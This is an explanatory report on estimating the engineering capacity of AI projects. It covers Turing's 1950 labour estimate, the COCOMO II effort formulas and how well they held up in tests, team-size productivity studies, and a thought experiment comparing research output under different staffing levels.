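# Forecasting how much engineering a single AI project can complete

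## What is being estimated, and the first estimate

Estimates of project capacity predict how much engineering one AI development effort can finish with a given staff, amount of computing power and budget. The subject grew out of software engineering, where managers have long had to predict how many people a program will need and for how long. It also borrows from the study of large construction projects, which tend to run late and over budget. Computing makes up a larger share of costs in AI than in ordinary software. At Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, it costs more than salaries, marketing and everything else combined, according to *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry.

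Laboratories need such estimates because they buy computing capacity long before they use it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, buys 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The amended filing for its share sale lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. The company pays for idle machines if it overestimates what it can use, and its researchers and customers compete for the same chips if it underestimates.

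Governments face a related question when they consider a national programme, because they need to know what the money would buy. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI its top recommendation. Forecasters also want to know how far one project could get ahead of the rest. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of AI development, projected that the leading company's computing power would grow fortyfold by December 2027, with a factor of about ten coming from growth in the world's stock of chips. Whether such a lead lasts depends partly on how quickly others can copy the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a follower who learned every technique on the day of a release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, during which the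 leader would keep advancing.

### One project, several kinds of output

In this report, an AI project is one organised effort, under one management and one budget, to build an AI system or the software and facilities it needs. A company such as OpenAI can be treated as a single project, but Google and Meta do much else besides, so the AI 2027 forecasters counted only the development efforts inside them that aim at general-purpose AI. Partnerships also make the boundary harder to draw. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models in its own products, on machines that OpenAI may not be able to use for research. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI follows each developer's own accounting of such arrangements, and warns that this choice may shift the estimates by around 10 to 25 per cent.

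The project's boundary matters more for a national programme. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) defined such a programme as a government-led project that pools private computing resources and spends a share of national output similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. They calculated that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times the computing power it would otherwise have. This increase would come from putting the same machines under one management, without making any extra chips.

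A project can produce working software, a trained model, a research result or a data centre, and no single unit measures them all. Engineers can measure software by its length or by the number of functions it performs, and they can test whether it works. A trained model consists mostly of numbers that a computer has adjusted over weeks of calculation, so the length of the code reveals little about the size of the job. The usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations in training, alongside the model's scores on tests. A research result has no length. A team may spend a year finding that a promising training method fails, which is worth knowing, but a forecaster who counted lines of code would record no output for that year.

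Data centres are measured in megawatts and numbers of chips, and their construction times vary widely. Berg and Ho note that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, when 16 months would normally be considered very impressive. They also cite an earlier Epoch AI finding that power plants of more than three gigawatts take around five years to build. A project that needs both a data centre and a new power plant has to wait for the slower one, unless it can find an existing supply of electricity.

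### From the size of the job to its cost

A full estimate goes through six steps, each of which takes the result of the one before.

1. The forecaster settles the size of the job, in whatever unit suits the output.
2. Dividing that size by the rate at which people work gives the effort. The unit is the person-year, the work of one full-time person in a year, which comes to 2,000 hours or 250 eight-hour days. Software engineers have published formulas that refine this division.
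3. Dividing the effort by the number of staff gives the calendar time, provided that the work splits cleanly. Some of it never does. Serial time is the calendar time taken by steps that must follow one another, and extra workers cannot shorten it.
4. The forecaster adds the computing power. Research compute is the part that goes on experiments, on generating data and on training, as opposed to serving customers. Within it, the final training run is the single run that produces the released model. Epoch AI separates it from the experimental "derisking runs" with which developers prepare for it.
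5. Wages, computing and facilities add up to a cost.
6. Last comes a correction from experience. A reference class is a set of finished projects similar enough to the planned one that their outcomes can help predict it. If projects in the class typically took half as long again as their planners expected, the forecaster lengthens the new estimate to match.

Errors multiply along the way. A forecaster who is out by a factor of two at each of the first four steps, always in the same direction, ends up out by sixteen. Even a step that looks like bookkeeping can add a good deal of uncertainty. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert the size of a training run into money as follows:

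cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves in practice. Denain and Wu assume Nvidia's H800 chip, which has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁴ operations needs about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. But they allow utilisation to range from 15 to 35 per cent and the price from $1.50 to $3.00, so the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. The estimate varies nearly fivefold even though the forecaster is assumed to know the size of the run exactly.

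AI agents complicate the sequence because they do work that would otherwise count as staff effort at the second step, while their cost counts as computing at the fourth. An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a terminal, where programmers type commands. According to *Leading AI companies*, an index of Epoch AI's findings, the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was recently doubling roughly every month.

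A forecast can also start from a budget. Berg and Ho supposed that for three years a government spent the share of US output that went to NASA at the peak of Apollo, about $244 billion a year at today's scale. They estimated how many chips this would buy, and calculated that those chips could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations in a 100-day training run. A parallel calculation from chip sales gave a somewhat larger figure, and they then checked whether there would be enough electricity. The method does not estimate how many engineers the project would need. Berg and Ho also name serial time as a weakness, since such a large jump in scale usually requires a series of smaller trial runs, which take time regardless of budget.

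### Turing's sixty workers

The British mathematician Alan Turing probably made the first estimate of this kind for an AI system. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer with storage for about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of picking correctly after five minutes. Late in the paper, he asked what it would take to reach that level of play.

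He thought the hardware was largely available and that the remaining work was programming. A store of 10⁷ digits was already practicable, and he saw little need for more speed because the parts of existing machines worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. To estimate the size of the program, he started from estimates of the brain's storage, which ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He leaned toward the lower end and supposed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a small fraction of it, so he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ digits, which by his own comparison is half the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He himself produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, he wrote, "about sixty workers" working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket".

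The arithmetic is short:

10⁹ digits ÷ 1,000 digits per worker per day = 1,000,000 working days

1,000,000 working days ÷ 60 workers ≈ 16,700 days each

16,700 days ÷ 50 years ≈ 333 days a year

So "steadily" has to mean 333 days a year, which leaves about a month for Sundays, holidays and illness together. With a modern working year of 250 days, the job takes 4,000 person-years, or eighty people working for fifty years or sixty people for sixty-seven. This correction is small, and the assumptions behind the figures matter far more.

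Turing's 10⁹ digits was a rough ceiling on the storage the machine would need, and he used it as the length of a program that people would write by hand. The labor required is proportional to that length. If 10⁷ digits had been enough, the job would have taken 40 person-years, which a small office could manage. At 10¹⁰, the bottom of the range for the whole brain, it would have taken 40,000 person-years, and at 10¹⁵, four billion.

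Turing assumed a constant rate of productivity, that of one exceptionally able programmer working on short programs. One program he mentions in the paper, which he had set up on the computer at Manchester, used 1,000 units of storage. If a unit is a binary digit, the planned program was a million times longer. He made no allowance for the possibility that work slows down as a program grows, or for training replacements, although fifty years is longer than most careers.

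The estimate also assumes that the work can be divided perfectly. By the same formula, 3,000 workers would finish in a year and a million workers in about a day, which is implausible. Turing knew that programmers get in each other's way. *Turing's Zeitgeist* (Carpenter and Doran, 2014) quotes a 1947 lecture in which he expected to need "efficient librarian types to keep us in order", but he included no such people among the sixty workers in his 1950 estimate.

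The only assumption Turing stated himself was that there would be no rework, with nothing going into the waste-paper basket. If the workers threw away half of what they wrote, the effort would double to 8,000 person-years on the modern calendar.

He also left out the last step, correcting the estimate against past outcomes, though he had one earlier estimate of his own to look back on. In 1945 he had designed a computer, the Automatic Computing Engine, for Britain's National Physical Laboratory and put its cost at £11,200, twenty times his annual salary. Carpenter and Doran describe that budget as the start of a long tradition of hopeless underestimates in computing. Many would include the 1955 Dartmouth proposal for a summer's research on AI in that tradition.

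It is hard to say how seriously Turing meant the sixty workers, but he seems to have given the figure more to show that the job was finite than as a plan. He immediately added that "some more expeditious method seems desirable", and proposed that programmers write something like a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then teach it. He hoped the child's mind would contain "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and assumed, as a first approximation, that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

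This spares the programmers from writing most of the thousand million digits, but it also undermines the rest of the estimate. Teaching is largely serial, since a pupil has to learn some things before others, so sixty teachers cannot educate a child in a sixtieth of the time. The estimate had also assumed no rework, whereas Turing did not expect a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution and hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can choose a change to fix it. But he didn't estimate the number of attempts, so the new approach gives no total that could be checked, as the estimate of sixty workers could.

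Modern developers train their models instead of writing them by hand, but they face the same difficulty. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6 per cent of it went on the final training runs of released models. They put the share at 12.3 per cent for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax, with wide margins of error. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A forecast based only on the finished model therefore leaves out most of the spending on compute.

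## From the size of a job to person-years

Turing assumed that programmers write at a constant rate, but software engineers later found that no constant rate fit their records. They replaced it with effort models, formulas that estimate person-months and calendar time from the size of a software job. The best known is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981. By 2000, he and his colleagues at the University of Southern California (USC) had rebuilt it as COCOMO II, using records from 161 projects to set its constants.

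### The COCOMO II formulas

The formula for effort in USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) is:

PM = A × Size^E × EM₁ × EM₂ × … × EM₁₇

- PM is the effort in person-months of 152 working hours each, a figure that already allows for holidays and sick leave.
- A is a constant, 2.94. It is roughly the number of person-months that a thousand lines would take if E were 1.
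- Size is the length of the program in thousands of lines of source code.
- E is an exponent that sets how fast effort grows with size.
- EM₁ to EM₁₇ are effort multipliers, which rate the product, the staff and the working conditions. A nominal (average) rating counts as 1 and changes nothing.

The exponent has a formula of its own:

E = B + 0.01 × (SF₁ + SF₂ + SF₃ + SF₄ + SF₅)

B is a constant, 0.91. The five scale factors (SF) rate how familiar the kind of product is, how flexible the requirements are, how far early design has dealt with the risks, how well the parties work together, and how mature the organisation's methods are. Their nominal values, 3.72, 3.04, 4.24, 3.29 and 4.68, add up to 18.97, so E is 1.0997 for an average project. Turing's constant rate corresponds to an E of 1. When E is above 1, doubling the program's size more than doubles the effort, mainly because more people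 have to communicate and more parts have to fit together.

Calendar time depends on the effort:

TDEV = C × PM^F, where F = D + 0.2 × (E − B)

TDEV is the development time in months, from when the team has settled the requirements until the finished program passes its acceptance review. C is 3.67 and D is 0.28.

The multipliers can matter as much as the exponent. At the 90th percentile of ability, the multiplier is 0.71 for analysts and 0.76 for programmers. At the 15th percentile, it is 1.42 for analysts and 1.34 for programmers. Replacing the stronger team with the weaker one therefore multiplies the estimate by 3.5.

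The USC Center for Software Engineering measures size in logical statements, leaves out commercial libraries, and adds code that the team discards because the requirements changed. A project that delivers 100,000 lines and discards another 20,000 for that reason goes into the formula as 120,000. A forecaster therefore has to estimate in advance how much code the team will discard.

### A job of 100,000 lines

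With every rating at nominal, a program of 100,000 lines works out as follows:

PM = 2.94 × 100^1.0997 ≈ 465 person-months

F = 0.28 + 0.2 × (1.0997 − 0.91) ≈ 0.318

TDEV = 3.67 × 465^0.318 ≈ 26 months

465 person-months ÷ 26 months ≈ 18 people

At 152 hours a month, the 465 person-months come to about 71,000 hours, or 35 person-years of 2,000 hours. (Dividing 465 by 12 gives 39 person-years, but of only 1,824 hours each.) Output is about 215 lines per person-month, or 11 per working day. The rate looks very slow partly because most of the people aren't writing code. In the USC Center for Software Engineering's draft staffing for the main construction phase of such a job, 34 per cent of the effort goes on writing the program, 24 per cent on testing and assessing it, and 16 per cent on design. Management, requirements and other support take the rest.

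Changing only the exponent gives these results:

| E | Scale factors | Effort for 100,000 lines | Calendar time | Average staff | Effort for 1,000,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | All at their best | 194 person-months | 16 months | 12 | 1,580 person-months |
| 1.0997 | All nominal | 465 person-months | 26 months | 18 | 5,850 person-months |
| 1.15 | "Average, large project" | 587 person-months | 30 months | 20 | 8,290 person-months |
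| 1.226 | All at their worst | 832 person-months | 37 months | 23 | 14,000 person-months |

The worst case takes 4.3 times as much effort as the best case at 100,000 lines, and nearly 9 times as much at a million. At the nominal exponent, writing a million lines as one system would take 5,850 person-months, compared with 4,650 for ten separate programs of 100,000 lines each.

The third row comes from an introductory example in the manual, which sets E at 1.15 without deriving it. A later example gives an effort of 466 person-months and a schedule of 26 months for a program of the same length, in line with the nominal ratings. A reader who copied the first example would overstate the nominal effort by a quarter. The 1.15 may be left over from the 1997 version of the model, whose constants give a nominal exponent of 1.153.

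A project can also finish sooner if it adds staff. According to the USC Center for Software Engineering, finishing in 75 per cent of the nominal time multiplies the effort by 1.43. For this job that means about 19 months, 665 person-months and 34 people, so saving a quarter of the time takes nearly twice the staff. The manual has no multiplier for schedules shorter than 75 per cent of nominal.

### Counting functions and asking experts

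Nobody knows how many lines a program will have before it is written, so one alternative is to count what the program will do. An analyst lists the inputs, outputs, inquiries, internal files and files shared with other systems, and gives each a weight between 3 and 15 according to its type and complexity. The total is the program's size in function points. For example, a program with ten average inputs at 4 points each, ten average outputs at 5 points each and five average internal files at 10 points each has 140 function points.

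COCOMO II users then convert the points to lines of code, at 53 lines per point for Java or 128 for C, so those 140 points come to about 7,400 lines of Java. The choice of language has a large effect on the estimated effort. At nominal settings, a hundred thousand lines of Java, or about 1,890 points, would take around 465 person-months. The same functions in C would need some 240,000 lines and around 1,230 person-months.

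Boehm and Valerdi (2008), in *Achievements and Challenges in Cocomo-Based Software Resource Estimation*, judged function counts a good match for business applications, which tend to have simple internal logic, and a poorer match for scientific and real-time control software. A language model is close to the worst case by that standard, because it takes in text and puts out text, so a count of its inputs and outputs would be tiny.

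The other option is to compare the job with earlier ones, often by judgement. Soundaramourty, Kilic and Chenchaiah (2026), in *Five Fatal Assumptions*, describe two common methods: planning poker, in which team members reveal their estimates simultaneously to expose disagreements, and T-shirt sizing, in which they label each piece of work small, medium, large or extra-large. Such methods are far more widely used than formulas. Carpenter, Wu and Eisty (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Predicting Cost and Duration*, report that over 60 per cent of developers have used agile estimation, which includes both methods, and under 10 per cent have used a prediction model.

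Estimating by analogy can also be automated. Schofield's tool, ANGEL, stores finished projects with features such as the number of screens, finds those most similar to a new project, and bases its estimate on their recorded effort. He tested it on about 250 past projects. Boehm and Valerdi cite another comparison, in which analogy beat the other methods in 60 per cent of cases and came last in 30 per cent. The method needs a similar past project, which is a serious limitation for anyone building something new.

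### How the models did when tested

The best-known independent test is by Kemerer (1986), in *An Empirical Validation of Software Cost Estimation Models*, published in full in 1987. He ran four models, including the original COCOMO and one based on function points, on 15 finished projects from an American consulting firm. Most were business programs in COBOL, and the average length was about 200,000 lines. The gap between estimated and actual effort, as a percentage of actual effort, averaged 85 per cent for the best model and 772 per cent for the worst. An underestimate can't be wrong by more than 100 per cent on this measure, so the largest averages must come from estimates that were several times too high.

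Kemerer next fitted a straight line between each model's estimates and the actual figures, which amounts to recalibrating the model for that firm. After this step the best model accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in effort. Much of the original error was therefore a bias shared by the estimates, which a correction for local conditions could remove. But the 88 per cent overstates the accuracy a planner could expect, because Kemerer fitted the line to the same 15 projects he tested it on and used their final line counts, which no planner has at the start.

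Boehm's group reported much better results for COCOMO II. According to Boehm and Valerdi, its estimates came within 30 per cent of actual effort for 75 per cent of projects, or 80 per cent with local calibration, and within 30 per cent of the actual schedule for 64 per cent. If that accuracy held for the job of 465 person-months, the true effort would have a 75 per cent chance of falling between about 360 and 665 person-months. It may well not hold, because the group measured it on the same 161 projects it had used to set the model's constants. The blog Shape of Code (2016) counts 23 fitted parameters, or seven projects for each, and accuses Boehm of over-fitting, which means matching the quirks of a sample instead of a general pattern.

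An outside test supports the suspicion. In *Accuracy of Contemporary Parametric Software Estimation Models*, Toka and Turetken (2013) ran COCOMO II and three commercial models on 51 completed projects from the International Software Benchmarking Standards Group (ISBSG), which collects records from many companies. COCOMO II missed by an average of 74 per cent on effort and 91 per cent on duration. The commercial models missed by 34 to 41 per cent on effort and did no better on duration. COCOMO II was at a disadvantage because the records covered only 11 of its 27 inputs and the researchers left the others at nominal. They had also dropped five projects with errors above 500 per cent, which made all four models look more accurate. Most of the projects were small, and none of the models had been calibrated locally.

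Calibrating COCOMO II takes little work. The USC Center for Software Engineering recommends using at least five finished projects from the same organisation. For each one, the analyst runs the formula without the constant A, subtracts the natural logarithm of the result from that of the actual effort, and averages the differences. Raising e to that average gives the local value of A. In an invented example with eight projects, A falls from 2.94 to 2.62, which lowers every later estimate by 11 per cent. Changing A scales every estimate by the same factor, so it can't correct estimates that are too high on some jobs and too low on others.

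### Why AI development fits these models badly

All of these methods need a size at the start, and an AI developer often has none. A team that wants a model to reach a certain test score doesn't know which training method will get there or how many will fail first. COCOMO II has a scale factor for unfamiliar work, but moving it from nominal to "thoroughly unprecedented" adds only 12 per cent to the effort of a 100,000-line job. In the manual's example of waste, a team discards one line for every five it delivers. By contrast, the AI developers that Denain and Wu examined spent most of their research compute on work other than final training runs, and a planner would have struggled to list that work in advance.

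The formula also leaves out whatever a model learns from data. If a developer trains on ten times as much data without adding a line of code, the estimate in person-months stays the same. The closest input is a multiplier for the size of the test database, which adds at most 28 per cent to the estimate.

Machine-written code also distorts estimates, and did so long before AI agents. The USC Center for Software Engineering cites a conversion project in which software translated 80 per cent of the old code automatically. COCOMO predicted 152 person-months, but the job took 35. The USC group therefore took automatically translated code out of the main formula and gave it a separate rate of 2,400 statements per person-month, eleven times the rate in the nominal example. Anyone who enters the line count of agent-written code into the main formula risks overestimating the effort in the same way.

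Soundaramourty and colleagues, who work at the network equipment company Cisco, make the most direct case that AI projects defeat ordinary estimates. Their target is T-shirt sizing, which in their view rests on five assumptions:

1. Effort grows in proportion to the work.
2. Experience with earlier projects carries over.
3. Extra staff shorten the schedule.
4. Teams can size and build the parts separately.
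5. Everyone can tell when the job is done.

They dispute the second by arguing that a chatbot for personnel questions is a poor guide to one for technical support, because the data differ and defects in the data may appear only during training or testing. They dispute the third by pointing out that a team has to collect data before cleaning it and evaluate a model before releasing it, and they cite earlier research that data work is often the longest phase. They dispute the fifth by describing a system that meets its accuracy target and then fails a legal or safety review.

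The argument is plausible, but the paper contains little evidence about estimates. The authors acknowledge that they ran no new study. They cite figures from other research as measures of estimation error, including a 39 per cent average drop in language models' performance when a conversation runs over several turns. That drop may help explain why a chatbot takes longer to build than expected, but it measures model performance, and the research did not compare planned hours with actual ones. The claim that going from 85 to 95 per cent accuracy often takes ten times the effort is not based on measured effort either.

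Their one case study is invented. In it, a team expects to build a support assistant in six to eight weeks, then discovers extra work at five checkpoints: three weeks on data, two on evaluation, three to five on safety and reliability, two on speed and cost, and one or two on release. This adds 11 to 14 weeks, for a total of 17 to 22, but the authors revise the estimate to 12 to 16. They recommend re-estimating at each checkpoint, which is sensible, but they haven't tested it.

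The criticism also applies only partly to COCOMO II. Boehm drops the first assumption through his exponent and the third through his schedule formula. He partly accounts for linked parts too. In the manual's example, changing two of ten modules means rechecking 17 of the 45 connections between them. The second and fifth assumptions are more serious problems. Local calibration helps little if earlier projects don't resemble the next one, and the schedule formula needs a fixed set of requirements at the start and an acceptance test at the end.

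### Language models as estimators

Language models can help with the sizing itself. In *Effort and Size Estimation in Software Projects*, Coelho, Xiong and colleagues (2024) sized what a food-delivery app would need to handle a request for a gourmet pizza delivered within 20 minutes. With conventional screens, they counted two data tables, one algorithm and four on-screen controls. Once users can type whatever they like, the app also has to handle related requests, so they had a language model generate six of these and list what the app would need to answer them all. The list came to 11 data sources, 22 algorithms and 11 interfaces. The example illustrates how a loosely specified product grows, but the total depends on how many requests the model is asked to generate, and they didn't compare it with the effort of building anything.

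Carpenter and colleagues trained a language model to predict effort. They turned ISBSG records into short written descriptions, each paired with the actual hours, and used them to fine-tune GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. They hoped to outperform both traditional methods and other machine-learning techniques while requiring less from the user. Missing data was a serious obstacle. They chose ten features for each project, but only 35 of 7,518 projects had all ten. Allowing up to three missing features gave them 228 projects. Allowing up to five gave them 3,904, but meant training on descriptions that could lack half the features.

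The record of older machine-learning estimators is a reason for caution about any such model. Boehm and Valerdi report that neural networks reached errors of about 10 per cent in some studies, but were often much less accurate on projects outside their training data. The choice of features is also a concern, because none of the ten measures the program's size, which is the most important input in COCOMO II. The sample description that Carpenter and colleagues print covers the team's experience and maximum size, the programming language and the type of application, and the matching answer is 1,112 hours.

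## How much more a larger staff completes

In COCOMO II, finishing a job a quarter sooner takes nearly twice the staff, because people and months are not interchangeable. The computer scientist Frederick Brooks gave the classic explanation in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Some tasks divide perfectly among workers, but others don't divide at all, such as pregnancy, which takes nine months "no matter how many women are assigned". Brooks wrote that many software tasks are like this because debugging has to go step by step.

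People can share most other tasks, but only if they communicate. Some of that communication is training. Brooks cited an estimate that a long project should expect to lose a fifth of its people each year, and their replacements have to learn both the technology and how the project works. In a university lecture on the book, Anderson (2000) noted that training adds to effort at worst linearly. Coordination can grow much faster. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, n people form n(n − 1)/2 links:

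- 10 people have 45 links.
- 100 people have 4,950 links.
- 1,000 people have 499,500 links.

Suppose each link between two people takes half an hour of each person's week, and everyone works 40 hours. Ten people then have 355 hours a week left for the work. That total peaks at 820 hours with about 40 people, then falls to zero at 81, when everyone spends the whole week in meetings. Brooks's law, that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", reflects both this lost time and the time experienced staff spend training newcomers.

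A hierarchy removes most of the links. Suppose a project puts 1,000 people into 100 teams of ten, each with a lead, puts the leads into ten groups of ten, and has the ten group heads talk to one another. If people otherwise talk only within their own team or group, there are 4,995 links, a hundredth of the original number. An organisation of 100 people built the same way has 495, so the number of links per person stays at about five as the staff grows. But a question from one engineer to another may have to pass through four managers, any of whom can misunderstand or delay it.

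### The parallelisation exponent

Forecasters often summarise all these losses in one number, the parallelisation exponent λ (lambda):

output = staff^λ

Staff and output are both measured relative to a starting point, so a staff of 2 means twice as many people and an output of 2 means twice as much work in the same time.

| λ | Output with twice the staff | Output with ten times the staff | Staff needed to double output |
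|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 1.62 times | 5 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.4 | 1.32 times | 2.5 times | 5.7 times |

The schedule penalty in COCOMO II implies a λ of about 0.45, since 1.9 times the staff yields a third more output per month.

The formula is easy to use but crude. If λ is positive, output always rises with staff, so the formula can't describe a project that slows down when people join. It also applies the same λ to a team of ten and a company of ten thousand.

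### Two studies of open-source teams

Open-source projects keep public records of who changed what and when. Two teams linked to ETH Zurich used these records to measure how output grows with staff, and reached opposite conclusions.

*How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) examined 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. It divided each project's history into five-day windows and compared the number of active developers in each window with the number of commits (sets of changes submitted together). On average, output grew as the number of active developers to the power 4/3, so twice as many developers produced 2.5 times as much. For the Apache web server, the exponent was about 1.5, so twice as many produced 2.8 times as much. The effect was weaker in large groups.

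They offered two explanations. One change can prompt others, for instance when somebody fixes a bug in it or builds on a new function. Contributions are also very uneven, and a larger group is more likely to include one of the few people who do most of the work. The second explanation seems too weak to account for the Apache result alone, because the spread of contributions there implies an exponent of about 1.1. Busy weeks may also attract people. If an approaching release brings in more developers and makes each work harder, output will rise faster than staff in the data, but a manager who hires more people in a quiet week won't get the same gain.

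Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) found the reverse in 58 popular projects, each with more than 50 active developers. They counted everyone who had contributed in the past 295 days as part of the team, and measured weekly output in commits and in the amount of text changed. According to Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, output per team member fell as team size to the power −0.75 for commits and −0.86 for text. Doubling the team therefore increased total output by only 19 per cent in commits and 10 per cent in text, since total output grew as team size to the power 0.25 and 0.14 respectively.

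Much of this fall, about −0.5 of the exponent on both measures, comes from the growing share of the team that contributed nothing in a given week. Among developers who were active that week, the exponents were −0.24 and −0.36. Volunteers can stop contributing without telling anyone, which salaried engineers can't easily do, so the fall would probably be smaller at a company. Scholtes and colleagues also concluded that the data were too scattered for reliable predictions.

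Maillart and Sornette attributed the disagreement largely to the choice of projects. Of the 164 projects in the earlier study, 134 had fewer than 50 developers, and the faster-than-proportional growth faded once more than 30 to 50 people were active at the same time. They also objected to the use of averages, which can mislead when a few people do most of the work.

Gut and Goldman (2024) tested this explanation in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* by running each team's method on the other team's projects. They then corrected a likely source of bias in each method and reran both. The table gives the number of projects in which output grew faster than staff.

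| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's original method | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Sornette's method, corrected | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's original method | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Scholtes's method, corrected | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

If the choice of projects explained the conflict, the results would follow the columns. They mostly follow the rows, so the methods mattered more.

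Sornette's method was biased because the team averaged only the 250-day periods in which the link between staff and output was statistically significant (p < 0.01). This filter tends to remove periods in which extra developers made little difference, and dropping it lowered the average exponent by 15 per cent. If the published exponent of 4/3 fell by the same proportion, doubling the staff would give about 2.2 times the output instead of 2.5.

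Scholtes's method made small teams look more productive than they were. Developers often write code privately and import it when they publish the project, so the record credits a tiny team with months of earlier work. Gut and Goldman corrected for this by leaving out the first 330 days of each project.

The corrections explain only about half of the disagreement. The two studies originally differed by 99 percentage points in the share of projects with faster-than-proportional growth. With both methods corrected and applied to all the projects, the gap is still 49 points. Some of the remaining gap may come from how each method defines a team, since one counts the people active in the same five days and the other counts nearly a year's contributors. Gut and Goldman didn't test the effect of these window lengths.

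### What a planner can take from the data

A larger study by Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), *Big Data = Big Insights?*, avoids several of these problems. It is not independent of the 2016 paper, because all three people who wrote that paper also worked on this one. Gote and colleagues sampled 201 active projects across ten size bands, from 2 people to 1,711, so that small projects wouldn't dominate. They merged the records of developers who used several names or email addresses, and removed the largest and smallest 2.5 per cent of commits to reduce the effect of imported code.

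Doubling the team cut output per person by 22 to 30 per cent, depending on the measure of output, so total output rose by a factor of 1.40 to 1.56. This corresponds to a λ between 0.49 and 0.64. These figures hold constant the number of colleagues whose code each developer edits and the share of edits made to other people's code. A growing team is likely to change both, so the actual effect of hiring could differ. Even with these controls, the model explains only about half of the variation in productivity. Gut and Goldman also found that removing extreme commits doesn't solve the import problem, perhaps because developers import code in small pieces.

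Gote and colleagues found some evidence for a best team size (7 or 19 people) on two of their eight measures, but that evidence disappeared once they controlled for how the teams collaborated. How a team divides the work may matter more than its exact size. Gut and Goldman cite a study by Murić and colleagues, which found that teams on projects with fewer than 20 contributors were more productive when a few developers did most of the work and others helped occasionally. Brooks recommended a similar arrangement, the "surgical team", in which a few specialists make most of the changes and the rest support them.

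Evidence from companies is less clear. Lavazza and colleagues, whose work Gut and Goldman also summarise, examined industrial projects in the ISBSG records and in most cases could not tell whether larger projects were more or less efficient. Larger projects were more efficient in Java and Visual Basic but less efficient in PL/I, an older language.

A λ of 0.5 to 0.65 is a reasonable starting point for a software project of up to about a thousand people, although it comes from comparing different open-source projects, not from adding staff to one project. None of the studies covers a workforce of 100,000, which is roughly the scale forecasters imagine for AI agents.

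### Three companies with the same computing power

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, with help from AI 2027 forecaster Eli Lifland, used a thought experiment to approach such numbers. They imagined three companies with the same total computing power, equal to 10 million of Nvidia's H100 chips running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
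|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Quality of staff | Nobody above the median at a leading company | The usual mix | All world-class |
| Total labour | About 16 person-years | 4,000 person-years | 10 million person-years |

NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company. AutomatedCorp represents the same company over one year with 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human and 50 times as fast.

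The argument starts with SlowCorp because people find it easier to imagine too few staff than a vast number. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match all the algorithmic progress (improvements in the methods for building AI) that SlowCorp makes in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar but involves a larger increase in headcount, so he expects AutomatedCorp to make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20 times. Anyone who expects only a slight speedup from this step has to explain why the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp would bring a much larger one.

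The estimate is modest given that AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as many person-years of labour as NormalCorp. A tenfold gain implies an exponent of only about 0.3 on total labour, and a twentyfold gain implies 0.38. Greenblatt and Lifland allowed for heavier losses in larger organisations. Their headcounts imply a λ of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 staff and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, so each step raises output about threefold.

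They acknowledge other differences between the two steps. People need time to get started, so a week may be worth much less than a fiftieth of a year. They suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks if this seems unfair. Losing the best researchers may also hurt more than raising everyone else to their level helps.

Adding labour might help much less than removing it hurts. Greenblatt and Lifland answer this general worry by imagining aliens who work 50 times more slowly than people and whose researchers are all of median ability. To these aliens, today's human companies would look the way AutomatedCorp looks to us. Greenblatt and Lifland see no reason to think that humans are in a special position and the aliens are not, unless there is evidence that returns drop sharply at the present level of staffing.

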